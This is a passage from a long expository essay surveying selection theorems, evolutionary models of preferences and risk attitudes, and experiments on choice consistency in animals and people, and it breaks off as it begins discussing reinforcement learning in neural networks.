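An extra assumption could be that the environment selects agents by how much of some resource they gain. According to *Understanding Selection Theorems*, the resource has to be measurable and exchangeable, like money, and each action has to work like a bet that uses up some of the resource and returns an amount that depends on the state of the world. The agents that do best under these conditions choose as expected utility maximisers would. The essay describes the conditions as strict. Reproductive fitness, for example, is a useful way to describe animals, but it isn't a basic physical quantity that they collect and use up. The theorem also assumes that such a resource exists, whereas a better theorem would explain how it arises.

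Even with money, the right utility function depends on how selection works. Suppose traders can repeatedly bet any part of their wealth at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning. Betting everything each time gives the highest average wealth, but leaves 99.4% of traders bankrupt after ten bets. A trader who bets a fifth of her wealth each time, and wins 60 bets out of 100, ends up with about 7.5 times what she started with. Betting a fifth each time maximises the expected logarithm of wealth. If selection acts on survivors after many bets, it will favour traders who behave as if their utility were the logarithm of their wealth.

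Another possibility is to select agents by one fixed ranking without telling them what it is. Nayebi's reasoning about bets shows how this could work. Suppose a selector values the beach at 1, the forest at 0.75 and the town at 0, and offers agents each pair of destinations equally often. An agent that chooses the worse of two destinations with probability w has a regret of

w × (better value − worse value) / better value.

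If the agent's average regret over the three pairs is 1%, it can choose the town over the beach or the forest at most 3% of the time, and the forest over the beach at most 12% of the time. Its choices will mostly follow the selector's ranking, most reliably where the options differ a lot.

A utility function would then describe the agent's choices among those three places well. But those choices wouldn't show that the agent contains an evaluator, because three memorised rules could produce them too. Its choices could show this only if it chose well among far more options than it could store separate rules for.

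Grace's point that owners favour consistency only if their own preferences are consistent also applies here. If human graders reward an AI for choosing the forest on gloomy days and the beach on sunny ones, Nayebi's theorem about lasting conditions implies that an AI with low enough regret must track the weather and choose accordingly.

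## Models and simulations of how evolution shapes preferences

Evolution selects animals by one fixed measure, the number of descendants they leave, though animals need not know this. Economists and biologists have modelled which preferences selection would produce. In the simplest models, selection favours animals that maximise expected utility, but in somewhat more realistic ones, the animals it favours often violate the axioms of expected utility theory without wasting anything.

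### Why an animal would inherit a utility function

Robson (2001), in *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?*, considers an individual that chooses many times between two unfamiliar options, each of which yields food at a rate that varies by chance. The individual can't have inherited an instruction about which option to take, because its ancestors never met either of them. But how many offspring its ancestors had did depend on how much they ate. If the individual inherits that relationship as a utility function, a simple rule is enough. For instance, it can try both options many times, average the utilities and stay with the one with the higher average. It needs no beliefs about probabilities, and over enough choices it has as many offspring as possible, whatever the options are.

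Robson also proves a converse, that if any rule performs this well for every possible pair of options, the individual's choices must fit that same utility function. The result concerns revealed preference, so the rule may not compute the function internally. It also covers only individuals that can cope with every possible pair. An animal that meets just a few kinds of gamble could do well without being so consistent.

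In Robson and Robalino's model, animals have to find each year's food for themselves. They compare evolution to the owner of a firm and the animal to its manager, who knows more about daily conditions. Suppose fruit grows by the river in half of all years and on the hill in the others. Searching the right place succeeds 80% of the time, and searching the wrong one succeeds 20% of the time. An animal with the fixed instruction "search by the river" succeeds 50% of the time on average, while an animal that wants fruit and can see where it grows succeeds 80% of the time. If fruit always grew by the river, the fixed instruction would do just as well. Robson's case for utility functions therefore depends on novelty, meaning conditions that change too quickly for a fixed response to evolve.

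It is less obvious why animals should want fruit instead of offspring, a question that Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, also raise. Robson and Robalino's answer is that an individual has too few offspring to learn from. In their example, option A yields two offspring with probability 2/3 and one with probability 1/3, and option B has the opposite odds. An individual tries each option once, commits to the one that produced more offspring, and picks at random after a tie. It commits to A with probability

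(2/3 × 2/3) + 1/2 × (4/9) = 2/3,

where 4/9 is the chance of a tie. A third of these experimenters end up with the worse option, so they average 1.56 offspring. Individuals born with a preference for A average 1.67, which makes their lineage about twice as large after ten generations. Robson compares inherited utilities to the scores that the chess program Deep Blue gave to positions when it couldn't calculate the rest of the game.

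### Drives instead of preferences

In all these models, an animal that predicts outcomes also assigns values to them. The philosopher Sterelny (2001), in *The Evolution of Agency and Other Essays*, objects that the two abilities need not evolve together. Other organisms compete with an animal, hunt it and deceive it, so it benefits from representing the world accurately. A reed warbler, for example, has to tell its own eggs from a cuckoo's similar-looking ones. But Sterelny asks what use a utility function would be to such an animal, since it could still choose what to do with a simple hierarchy of drives, in which fear always overrides hunger and hunger always overrides rest.

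In later work, Sterelny argued that such a hierarchy can be enough because an animal's own body, unlike a cuckoo, gains little from deceiving it. Spurrett, who sees preferences as a means of selecting actions efficiently, replies that even honest signals from the body can be hard to interpret. For example, artificial sweeteners trigger the receptors that detect sugar. To sense whether it is cold, a person has to combine signals from unevenly distributed receptors. There are about eight cold receptors for each warm one on the nose and four on the cheeks.

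Spurrett suspects that the disagreement is partly verbal, because a drive that represents the urgency of a need already does much of what he means by a preference. That seems right, but preferences then give weaker support to the argument from planning, because a set of drives with strengths evaluates outcomes in a sense but may not rank them consistently.

Spurrett gives several reasons why selection for intelligent behaviour probably won't produce agents that evaluate world states consistently. Brains save capacity by grouping options, so an animal may choose between foraging and resting without comparing any particular food with any particular resting place. Brains also seem to evaluate options in several places at once, which is quick but can produce conflicting evaluations. His example is an addict who has stopped taking a drug but whose attention still turns to anything associated with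 it.

### Independent and shared luck

If an animal has a utility function, evolutionary models can predict its attitude to risk. When each individual's luck is independent of everyone else's, good and bad luck average out in a large population, so the type with the most expected offspring grows fastest. Selection then favours maximising expected utility, where the utility of an amount of food is the expected number of offspring it produces.

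In the same models, selection favours consistency over time. Offspring produced later count for less, because the parent may die first and because each later birth is a smaller share of a growing population. If a parent has a 90% chance of surviving each year and the population grows by 2% a year, an offspring next year counts for 0.9/1.02 = 0.88 of one this year. Even if survival changes with age, an offspring produced at 30 has the same value relative to one produced at 31 whether the parent is now 20 or 29, so the parent has no reason to make a plan and then reverse it.

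Robson (1996), in *A biological basis for expected and non-expected utility*, shows that the attitude to risk changes when individuals share their luck, as they do in a drought. Suppose a safe option yields 2.2 offspring, while a risky one yields 1 or 4 with equal chances. (The safe figure is an average, since nobody has a fifth of a child.)

| Type | Growth per generation | Descendants per founder after ten generations |
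|---|---|---|
| Safe | 2.2 | 2,656 |
| Risky, independent luck | (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 | 9,537 |
| Risky, shared luck | √(1 × 4) = 2 | 1,024, if half the generations are good |

If each risk-taker's luck is independent, half of them in each generation have four offspring and half have one. If they share the same luck, the whole lineage multiplies by four in a good generation and by one in a bad one. One good and one bad generation together multiply it by 4, whereas two safe generations multiply a lineage by 2.2 × 2.2 = 4.84. After ten generations, the average size over all possible histories is still 9,537, but a few very lucky histories account for most of it. The lineage with shared luck has a 38% chance of being ahead of the safe one after ten generations and about a 10% chance after a hundred.

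Both versions of the risky option give an individual an even chance of 1 or 4 offspring. Selection favours the risky option over the safe one when each individual's luck is independent, but favours the safe one when all individuals share the same luck. No utility function that depends only on an individual's own number of offspring fits both rankings.

Robson points out that selection can even favour a gamble that looks worse in every respect. For example, an individual that considered only its own offspring would prefer a shared gamble between 1.1 and 4.1 offspring to an independent gamble between 1 and 4. But lineages that take the shared gamble grow by a factor of √(1.1 × 4.1) ≈ 2.12 per generation, while those that take the independent one grow by a factor of 2.5.

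The result depends partly on how the model treats time. Robson and Robalino report that the difference between shared and independent risk disappears if births and deaths happen continuously at rates that don't depend on age. The difference generally returns when the rates do depend on age, but shared risk is then not always worse than independent risk. They also describe experiments by Ryan Oprea and Robalino in which people were more averse to shared risk, even when they shared it only with the others in the laboratory.

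### A population of different maximisers

Under shared luck, a lineage can do better than 2.2 if some of its members take the risk and others don't. If a share a of them takes it, the lineage grows at

√[(2.2 + 1.8a) × (2.2 − 1.2a)].

This is highest when a is about 31%. Average offspring are then 2.75 in a good generation and 1.83 in a bad one, and the growth rate is 2.245. The gain per generation is small, but after a hundred generations the mixed lineage is nearly eight times as large as one that always makes the safe choice.

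A population can produce this mixture if every individual takes the risk with a probability of 31%. Such an individual strictly prefers a lottery between the two options to either option alone. An expected utility maximiser never has this preference, because the lottery's expected utility can't exceed that of the better option.

*Evolutionary Foundation for Heterogeneity in Risk Aversion* (Heller and Nehama, 2023) models a population whose members have fixed preferences but differ in how cautious they are. In each generation, they choose between a safe option and a risky one whose outcome is the same for everyone who takes it. Suppose the risky option pays 1 or 4 with equal probability. In the best population, the boldest members value this gamble at its mean, 2.5, and the most cautious value it at its harmonic mean, 1.6 (1 divided by the average of 1/1 and 1/4). Everyone takes the risk if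 the safe option is worth 1.6 or less, and no one does if it is worth 2.5 or more. Between those values, the more cautious members choose the safe option and the others take the risk.

The best distribution of attitudes is complicated, but Heller and Nehama's numerical analysis shows that a simple one does nearly as well. Each individual maximises the expected value of

u(x) = x^(1 − r) / (1 − r),

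where r measures caution and is spread evenly between 0 and 2 (at r = 1 the utility is the logarithm of x). In the example, an individual with r = 0.6 values the gamble at about 2.2. The 30% of the population with a lower r take the risk, which is almost exactly the ideal share.

The advantage of a mixed population can be much greater than in this example. Heller and Nehama consider a safe option that yields 1 offspring and a risky one that yields either 4 or 0.25. They calculate that the population doesn't grow if everyone makes the same choice, but grows by 25% per generation if half take the risk.

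Expected utility maximisers can therefore survive selection even when individuals share the same luck. A population of identical individuals who choose at random can grow as fast as a population of different individuals who each maximise a fixed utility function, so selection for growth alone need not favour either. However, Heller and Nehama's result assumes that the same range of attitudes to risk reappears in every generation and that there is only one risky option at a time.

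Expected utility also returns if the outcome is an individual's share of the next generation instead of its number of offspring. With 31% taking the risk, the expected share, relative to the average individual, is

- Risky: 0.5 × 4/2.75 + 0.5 × 1/1.83 = 1
- Safe: 0.5 × 2.2/2.75 + 0.5 × 2.2/1.83 = 1

so both options are equally good. But to maximise its share, an individual has to know what everyone else is doing, which Heller and Nehama consider implausible for most of our evolutionary past.

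### Circular choices that waste nothing

Even when luck is independent, the best attitude to risk can change with conditions. Suppose a bird needs four seeds to survive a mild night and six to survive a cold one. One bush always yields five seeds, and another yields none or ten with equal chances. The bird should choose the first bush before a mild night and the second before a cold one. Its preferences between amounts of seed vary with the weather, although it always prefers to survive. Robson and Robalino show that a type that adjusts its attitude to risk in response to signals about its environment outgrows any type with a fixed attitude.

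Sometimes the signal comes from the options themselves. The biologists John McNamara, Alasdair Houston and colleagues have modelled animals that get as much food as possible and yet choose in a circle, because the food in front of them now indicates what they are likely to find soon. A small example shows how this can happen. A bird has three minutes to feed and meets two foods, of which it can eat one:

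- A berry gives 6 units of energy and takes one minute to eat.
- A fig gives 8 units and takes two minutes.
- A nut gives 10 units and takes three minutes.

In the remaining time, the bird gathers other food. Berries and figs grow together in rich places, as do figs and nuts, and the bird gathers 3 units a minute there. Berries and nuts grow together only in poor places, where it gathers 1 unit a minute.

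| On offer | Energy after three minutes | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| Berry or fig | 6 + 2 × 3 = 12, or 8 + 1 × 3 = 11 | Berry |
| Fig or nut | 8 + 1 × 3 = 11, or 10 | Fig |
| Nut or berry | 10, or 6 + 2 × 1 = 8 | Nut |

The bird prefers the berry to the fig, the fig to the nut and the nut to the berry. Each choice gives it the most energy it can get, so there is no inefficiency for selection to remove. Its preferences are circular if the outcome is only the chosen food, but consistent if the outcome is the total energy it gets.

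Circular choices leave the bird worse off when the signal is wrong. If an experimenter offers the same pairs in a cage where other food is always scarce, a bird that keeps its old habits will take the berry over the fig and end up with 8 units instead of 9. Such habits could explain some of the intransitive choices researchers have observed in animals. According to Spurrett, Okasha discusses several other scenarios in which violating transitivity is arguably the best policy.

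### Utilities that change with the circumstances

Robson and Robalino think that utility is a physical quantity in the brain that drives choices. They cite an experiment in which two monkeys received unexpected rewards of juice, and the firing rates of their dopamine neurons closely followed the utilities that the experimenters had inferred from the monkeys' choices between gambles. But a physical quantity has limits, since neurons can only fire so fast and a brain can easily confuse two nearly equal values.

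Robson and Samuelson (2011), in *The evolution of decision and experienced utilities*, use these limits to explain a puzzle about happiness. Students in Michigan expected people in California to be more satisfied with their lives, but students in both states reported about the same satisfaction. Psychologists distinguish the decision utility that guides a choice from the experienced utility that follows it. Some conclude that people who overestimate the benefits of moving are making a mistake.

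In Robson and Samuelson's model, an agent makes a choice in each of two periods, and the first choice affects what is best in the second. Suppose outcomes range from 0 to 100, utilities range from 0 to 1, and the agent can't distinguish utilities that differ by less than 0.05. If the utilities are spread evenly across the outcomes, the agent notices only differences of at least 5 points. Moving to California leads to an outcome between 60 and 80, and staying leads to one between 20 and 40. Once the agent has moved, it would choose better if the whole utility scale covered only outcomes from 60 to 80, because it could then notice differences as small as 1 point.

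On the new scale, an outcome of 70 feels like 0.5. But if the agent had stayed, the scale would have covered 20 to 40, and an outcome of 30 would also have felt like 0.5. An agent that foresaw this would have no reason to move. The agent therefore has to make the first choice using the original scale, on which the two outcomes are worth 0.7 and 0.3. Selection favours agents that don't anticipate how their feelings will adjust, and the gap between the two utilities helps them choose well in both periods.

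The value of the same state falls from 0.7 to 0.5 between the two periods, although both choices follow the same ranking of outcomes. A researcher who looked for a utility function inside the agent by measuring these values directly could wrongly conclude that the agent was inconsistent.

In a simpler model, Robson and Robalino show how quickly such a scale should adapt. An animal compares two outcomes between 0 and 1 but can tell only which of ten bands each falls into, so it guesses when both fall into the same one. Its error rate is lowest, at 5%, when an outcome is equally likely to fall into any of the ten bands. If all outcomes are equally likely, the bands should therefore be equally wide. If high outcomes then become much more common (so that the chance of an outcome below x changes from x to x⁵), an animal that kept the old bands would choose wrongly 13.7% of the time.

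A simple learning rule avoids this. Whenever an outcome lands in a band, that band narrows slightly. In a simulation of 100,000 steps, with such a change after step 20,000, the bands moved to their new best positions. Average utility rose sharply and then returned to its old level, although outcomes stayed better than before. This resembles the "hedonic treadmill", people's tendency to return to their usual level of happiness after their lives improve.

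At any one time, this animal never ranks a lower outcome above a higher one. But its choices between gambles could reverse if it based them on the same utilities. With very fine bands, the utility of an outcome equals the share of outcomes below it. Consider a certain 0.8 and an even chance of 0.5 or 1:

| | Certain 0.8 | Even chance of 0.5 or 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.8 | (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 |
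| After the change | 0.8⁵ = 0.33 | (0.5⁵ + 1)/2 = 0.52 |

The animal would take the certain outcome before the change and the gamble afterwards, because adapting to one kind of choice would have made it inconsistent in another.

### Modelling what others want

Animals that live together also benefit from predicting each other. Robson and Robalino use a model they published in 2016 to explain why it can be useful to attribute preferences to others. An individual that works out what a neighbour wants can apply that knowledge to situations neither of them has met before, whereas one that only memorises what the neighbour did in each situation has to start again in every new one.

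For example, ten outcomes form 45 pairs. If a neighbour ranks the outcomes consistently, seeing the neighbour's choices between the nine pairs that are adjacent in the ranking is enough to predict the other 36. Robalino, Robson and Erik Kimbrough ran experiments to test how well people could predict another player's choices from that player's earlier ones. They found that this ability was related to measures of autism, which many psychologists associate with difficulty in understanding what others think and want.

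Modelling a neighbour's preferences in this way works only if they are fairly stable. If Ben's ranking changes overnight, someone who learned it on Monday can't use it to predict where he will drive on Tuesday. But the advantage goes to the person who predicts, so selection wouldn't necessarily make Ben more consistent. Being predictable could bring him partners, or it could make him easier to exploit.

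### Simulated competition

The models above mostly calculate which type would grow fastest, whereas simulations let many types compete. *Evolution of value-based decision-making preferences in the population* (Pulcu, 2017) started with equal numbers of 15 strategies, each combining one of three attitudes to risk with one of five ways of weighing probabilities. Only those that weighed probabilities without bias maximised expected utility. The strategies chose between random gambles for 100 generations in each of 10,000 environments. They sometimes chose the worse option, more often when the two were close in value.

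When competition was strongest, the two unbiased strategies that were risk-neutral or risk-seeking took over in 98% of the environments. This supports the idea that selection favours expected utility maximisers. But when Pulcu increased the number of strategies to 480, the most successful one was risk-seeking and underestimated probabilities, which violates the independence axiom.

The way the agents make mistakes may explain part of this. In Pulcu's simulation, agents that like risk raise each amount to a power greater than 1, which also enlarges the differences between options. With a typical level of noise, an agent that values 4 and 5 at face value chooses the 5 about 63% of the time. An agent that raises both to the power 1.5 values them at 8 and 11.2, and chooses the 5 about 85% of the time. A liking for risk could therefore spread because it makes choices less random, even if taking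 risks brings no advantage.

In *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, Korb and Brumley (2015) simulated the evolution of utilities. They started from a theory by the economists Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels that utilities correct prediction errors. An animal that could perfectly predict how each action affects its chances of reproducing would need no separate liking for food or sex. But suppose action A leads to offspring 20% of the time and the alternative 10%, and the animal estimates the alternative correctly but puts A at 5%. An extra utility of 0.15 for A exactly makes up for the error.

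Some economists inferred that the strength of a preference reflects only how wrong the animal's predictions are, and is unrelated to how much the action helps it reproduce. Korb and Brumley replied that this follows only if the errors are random. If animals tend to underestimate good actions, those actions will acquire high utilities.

They tested this on a grid of 41 by 41 cells, starting with 40 random agents. An agent chose A if

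its estimate for A − its estimate for the alternative + its utility for A > 0.

Successful agents produced a slightly mutated offspring in a neighbouring cell. Each run lasted 501 steps, and Korb and Brumley repeated each set-up 30 times. Utility correlated positively with number of offspring when agents underestimated A, and negatively when they overestimated it. Both correlations were only about 0.012 in size, so each accounted for roughly 0.01% of the variation.

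In a second experiment, Korb and Brumley varied when utilities and predictions began to evolve. When agents at first underestimated A, its average utility reached 0.84 if utilities had a head start of 150 steps, but only 0.40 if predictions had the same head start. They see this as support for their view that animals had feelings before they could predict much, and that later improvements in prediction didn't remove those feelings. The comparison is not entirely fair, because utilities that started later also had less time to evolve.

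The simulation supports the theory of exact correction less well than the paper suggests. When agents' estimates were accurate from the start and never changed, the average utility of A still rose to 0.74, even though there was no error to correct. This happened because only the sign of the sum affects what an agent does. In the example with estimates of 5% and 10%, a utility of 0.06 leads to the same choice as one of 0.9. As long as A is the better action, selection removes utilities that are too low but doesn't limit how high the others drift. The simulation also can't test whether selection would remove circular preferences, because agents that only choose between two actions can't have them.

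## How consistent the choices of animals and people are

If selection removes inconsistent preferences, the effect should be visible in living animals, because selection has shaped their ancestors for hundreds of millions of years. Researchers can test this from behaviour alone. They offer an animal several options, record what it chooses, and check whether any fixed utility function over those options would produce the same choices. The results vary widely and don't correspond to how intelligent the species is.

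### Pairs and decoys

The simplest test offers three options, two at a time, and checks whether the choices form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Animals rarely choose the same way every time, so researchers usually say that an animal prefers A to B if it takes A in more than half of the trials. Under weak stochastic transitivity, an animal that prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Strong stochastic transitivity also requires the preference for A over C to be at least as strong as each of the other two. For example, an animal that takes A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time must take A over C at least 80% of the time.

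With only three options, an animal can easily pass the weak test by luck. Suppose it has no preferences and chooses at random, an odd number of times for each pair to avoid ties. One option in each of the three pairs will win the majority by chance, which makes eight equally likely patterns. Only two of them are circular, so the animal will look transitive three times out of four. The test is informative only with many trials and clear majorities.

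A second test adds a decoy, an option that is worse than at least one of the others. In *Brainless slime mould makes decisions like humans*, the science journalist Yong gives the example of diners who choose a £5 bottle of wine over a £25 one, but choose the £25 bottle when the list also includes one for £1,000. If each wine had a fixed value for them, adding a bottle they don't want would not change their choice. The principle of regularity is that adding an option should never make an animal choose one of the existing options more often.

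### Birds and bees

Shafir (1994), in *Intransitivity of preferences in honey bees*, let bees choose between pairs of artificial flowers that differed in nectar volume and a second feature. He was comparing the theory that a bee gives each flower its own value with the theory that it compares the two flowers directly. Some of the bees had intransitive preferences. Twelve made choices that fitted both theories.

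Waite (2001), in *Intransitive preferences in hoarding gray jays*, also found intransitive choices, and concluded that an option's value to a jay depended on what it was paired with. A simple rule shows how this can happen. Suppose a bird takes the nearer food unless the other has at least two more seeds, and meets these options:

- A: one seed, one metre away
- B: two seeds, two metres away
- C: three seeds, three metres away

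The bird takes A over B and B over C, because the nearer food in each pair has only one seed fewer. But it takes C over A, because C has two more. The bird can choose this way by comparing the two foods in front of it, without storing a value for each. This matters for the argument that stored values require few resources, because a bird that compares features directly may need even fewer and still make circular choices.

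In *Context-dependent violations of rational choice in honeybees (Apis mellifera) and gray jays* (2002), adding a decoy shifted the preferences of bees and jays between the original two options. Bateson et al. (2002) describe similar results for rufous hummingbirds. The birds avoided risk when they chose between two flowers that differed in how much their nectar varied, but when there were three flowers, they preferred the one with the middle amount of variation. All four birds tested with both two and three flowers chose that flower more often when there were three, which violates regularity.

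Some other animals resist decoys, sometimes in one kind of choice and not another. Frog-eating bats ignore a decoy sound, while a decoy changes fruit-eating bats' preferences between fruits. Hummingbirds are inconsistent about nectar concentration and volume but not about flower length.

### Choosing without a brain

The slime mould *Physarum polycephalum* is a single giant cell with no neurons. It spreads toward food and avoids bright light, which damages it. Latty and Beekman (2010) found in *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism* that its choices between pairs of foods were transitive, but that adding a decoy could change them.

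In one test, the moulds could go to a dark patch with 3% oatmeal or a brightly lit patch with 5%, and they went to each equally often. Latty and Beekman then added a dark patch with 1% oatmeal. The moulds mostly ignored it, but now about 80% went to the dark 3% patch and about 20% to the lit one.

This result is less decisive than it looks, because an agent that is exactly indifferent between two foods can let anything settle the choice, including a decoy, without violating its preferences. Exact indifference would be a coincidence, though. The result also counts against a looser theory, on which each food's utility varies at random from trial to trial but doesn't depend on what else is on offer. On that theory, adding a food can make the agent choose the 3% patch less often, but not more often.

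Beekman and Latty (2015), in *Brainless but Multi-Headed*, conclude that an organism doesn't need neurons to choose by comparing options instead of valuing each one separately, and that organisms may generally decide this way. They also report that the faster a slime mould decides between three foods, the less likely it is to pick the best one. Each part of the mould's single cell pulses faster when it touches food and slower in the light, and these many local reactions together produce the decision by directing the flow of the whole cell.

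According to *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects*, the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, violates both transitivity and regularity because one option alters how a single sensory neuron responds to another. This distortion arises before the worm could evaluate the options. Even a perfectly consistent evaluator that received the neuron's signals would then choose in a circle, preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because the signal for each option would depend on which other options were present.

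### Ant colonies and single ants

When a *Temnothorax* ant colony needs a new home, scouts inspect possible sites and recruit nestmates to the ones they find. Edwards and Pratt (2009), in *Rationality in collective decision-making by ant colonies*, offered 26 colonies two nests, each with a different advantage, along with decoy nests. The decoys did not affect the colonies' preferences.

Sasaki and Pratt (2011), in *Emergence of group rationality from irrational individuals*, gave isolated ants and whole colonies the same difficult choice between two nests. The isolated ants changed their preference after visiting an unattractive third nest, but the colonies did not.

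Scientific American's *Mindless Collectives Better at Rational Decision-Making Than Brainy Individuals* reports Pratt's explanation that an ant in a colony typically knows only one site, so it can't make a misleading comparison. The colony is consistent partly because each ant knows so little. In Bales's company boards, by contrast, majority votes can be circular even though each member's preferences are consistent.

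Dividing a decision among many parts doesn't guarantee consistency, because the slime mould also does this and its choices can be inconsistent. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* describes a mechanism that ant colonies and slime moulds share, in which the more ants or cell material an option has attracted, the more it goes on to attract. This usually produces quick decisions, but whether they are consistent depends on the circumstances. A January 2026 paper on the same group of ants, *Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants*, notes that in earlier work colonies did better than individuals at a difficult perceptual task, while individuals did better when the task was easy.

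### Monkeys and their drinks

The most detailed evidence of consistency in animals comes from two rhesus monkeys. Pastor-Bernier, Plott and Schultz (2017), in *Monkeys choose as if maximizing utility*, showed them two bundles on a touch screen, each containing set amounts of the same two drinks. The researchers kept one bundle fixed. In the other, they raised the amount of one drink by 0.1 ml and varied the amount of the second until the monkey chose each bundle half the time.

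These points of indifference give an exchange rate. One monkey would trade about two units of blackcurrant juice for one of grape juice, but would trade blackcurrant for strawberry at roughly one to one. When both parts of the bundle were blackcurrant juice, the rate was also about one to one, as it should have been.

An indifference curve joins equally good bundles. Two curves for different levels of utility must never cross, because the bundle at the crossing would be exactly as good as every other bundle on both curves, even though some of those bundles contain more of both drinks than others. The researchers measured 660 points and fitted 53 curves to them, and no two curves from the same set of drinks crossed. The curves also predicted further choices. The monkeys' preferences were transitive and stayed the same when the number of bundles on offer changed.

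But the monkeys didn't choose the better bundle every time. Pastor-Bernier and colleagues tested whether the monkeys chose it more often, so the result fits a stable ranking with a lot of noise. The monkeys had also practised a narrow task for months. In *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options*, researchers adapted the same test for people, who chose between pairs of milkshakes with different amounts of fat and sugar.

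Monkeys are less consistent about risk. *Risky choice* reports thousands of choices that three monkeys made between gambles. The researchers changed the probabilities in both gambles of a pair in ways that shouldn't affect which one an animal prefers if it obeys the independence axiom. The monkeys seldom reversed a preference outright, but they often chose the same gamble noticeably more or less often than before (60% of the time instead of 80%, say). A model in which they overweight some probabilities and underweight others fitted their choices better than expected utility did. The paper suggests that reversals may have been rare because the monkeys had long experience with the gambles.

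The violations were about as frequent and as strong as those reported for people, who also show the Allais pattern. Seak, Ferrari-Toniolo and colleagues (2023) compared the two species in *Systematic comparison of risky choices in humans and monkeys* and again found that they made similar choices. Whatever made people so much better than monkeys at planning doesn't seem to have made their choices much more consistent with the independence axiom.

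### Scoring people with a budget

Economists often measure how inconsistent somebody is by looking at their choices under a budget. Suppose Anna has €12 to spend on crisps and juice on each of two days, and always prefers more of each to less.

| | Crisps | Juice | Anna buys | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | €2 | €1 | 5 crisps, 2 juices | €9 |
| Tuesday | €1 | €2 | 2 crisps, 5 juices | €9 |

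On Monday, she could have bought Tuesday's basket and had €3 left for more juice, so she must prefer Monday's basket. But on Tuesday she could have bought Monday's basket and had €3 left for more crisps, which implies the opposite preference. No utility function that rises with both goods is consistent with both purchases.

The generalised axiom of revealed preference forbids such contradictions in chains of any length. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that a finite set of purchases satisfies it if and only if some utility function that rises with every good explains them all. His efficiency index measures how badly somebody breaks the axiom. It is the largest share of each budget that we can count without a contradiction. If we count just under €9 of Anna's €12, neither basket was affordable when she bought the other, so the contradiction disappears. Her index is 9/12 = 0.75, while a perfectly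 consistent shopper scores 1.

The test can detect inconsistency only if each day's budget allows some baskets that the other day's doesn't. If prices had stayed the same and Anna had just had more money on Tuesday, she could have spent it all each day on any basket and still scored 1. A perfect score also doesn't mean that the choices are sensible. Suppose somebody divides tokens between a red and a blue account, only one of which will pay out, with equal chances for each. She always puts everything in red, even when the same budget would buy twice as many blue tokens. She still scores 1, because her choices fit a utility function that counts only red tokens.

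In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave a task like this to a large panel of Dutch adults. Each person decided 25 times how to divide tokens between two accounts, and a computer drew a new exchange rate at random each time. One budget might allow 80 red tokens, 50 blue ones or a mix in between, and the next might favour blue.

Consistency varied widely. An earlier, 2011 version of the paper reports higher scores among men, the young and people with more education. In both versions, a score one standard deviation higher was associated with 15–19% more household wealth. This association hardly changed when the researchers controlled for income, education, family structure, risk tolerance and the results of a personality test. The score may therefore measure a general ability to make good financial decisions, though managing wealth may also give people practice at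 such decisions.

Education is only an indirect measure of cognitive ability. In *Cognitive skills affect economic preferences, strategic behavior, and job attachment*, Burks, Carpenter and colleagues (2009) measured it directly in about a thousand trainee truck drivers. The trainees chose repeatedly between gambles and certain sums, and between smaller payments soon and larger ones later. Somebody who accepts $5 instead of a gamble but then refuses $6 for the same gamble is inconsistent. Trainees with higher cognitive scores made fewer inconsistent choices. Some of the difference may come from trainees misreading the task, which would be weak evidence about their preferences.

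Children's abilities grow for years, so their consistency can be compared across ages. In *GARP for Kids*, Harbaugh, Krause and Berry (2001) had second-graders, sixth-graders and university students choose between combinations of snacks and fruit juice. The second-graders were the least consistent, but they did much better than random choosers. The sixth-graders, who were about eleven, were roughly as consistent as the university students. The children's consistency had no clear connection with their mathematical ability. On a task this simple, consistency seems to stop improving long before reasoning does, so a link with cognitive ability may appear mainly when the choices are hard to work out.

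### What the choices can tell us about selection

A slime mould passes a transitivity test that some bees fail. People can plan years ahead, but an expensive bottle of wine sways their choices. Comparisons between species are rough because a bee choosing between flowers faces a different problem from a monkey choosing between bars on a screen. The comparison between single ants and ant colonies is better controlled because both faced the same nests. The colonies, which have no central decision-maker, were more consistent than the single ants.

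Consistent choices over a few goods are also a long way from a consistent ranking of world states. If each of two drinks comes in 11 possible amounts, there are 121 bundles. With ten goods there are

11¹⁰ = 25,937,424,601.

A monkey could rank all 121 bundles with perfect consistency and still have no settled way to trade juice against sleep, safety or the company of other monkeys. The drinks experiment also kept conditions fairly steady. The researchers expected a monkey that had drunk its fill to value additional liquid differently, so any utility function for drinks would have to include how thirsty the animal was.

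Inconsistent choices can also be useful, as in the models where food on offer now is a clue to food later. Trimmer (2013) reaches the same conclusion about decoys in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*. In July 2026, *Phantom decoys alter perceived missed opportunity costs and increase risky foraging decisions* reported that mice changed how they foraged because of a food they couldn't reach. The paper argues that this may be a reasonable response in the wild, where food out of reach suggests what else might be nearby. If so, selection could have produced the inconsistency instead of failing to remove it, and an experimenter who sees only the choices often can't tell which happened.

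The link between consistency and wealth doesn't show whether selection favours consistency either. Selection would favour consistent people only if consistency were at least partly heritable and led to more surviving descendants, and wealth is a poor measure of how many descendants a person leaves. Schooling or practice could also explain much of the difference between two people's scores. A direct test would measure consistency in many animals of one species, count the offspring each one left, and check whether the offspring of consistent parents were more consistent too.

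## What reinforcement learning produces in trained networks

Researchers can rerun an artificial neural network's training and save copies of the network throughout. They can also search its activations (the numbers it computes in response to an input) for anything that evaluates outcomes, and alter individual activations to see whether its behaviour changes. They can't rerun a honeybee's evolution or alter its brain this precisely.

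### What a reward changes

Reinforcement learning makes a network more likely to repeat whatever it did before a reward. Suppose a network steers a robot by giving left and right a score each, and goes right with probability

e^(right score) / (e^(left score) + e^(right score)).

After each action, the simplest training algorithm raises the score of the chosen direction by

learning rate × reward × (1 − probability of that direction)

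and lowers the other score by the same amount. If both scores start at 0, the learning rate is 1 and the robot gets a reward of 1 for going right, the scores become 0.5 and −0.5. The probability of going right rises from 50% to 73%. In a real network, the scores depend on millions of internal numbers, and the algorithm adjusts all of those that contributed.

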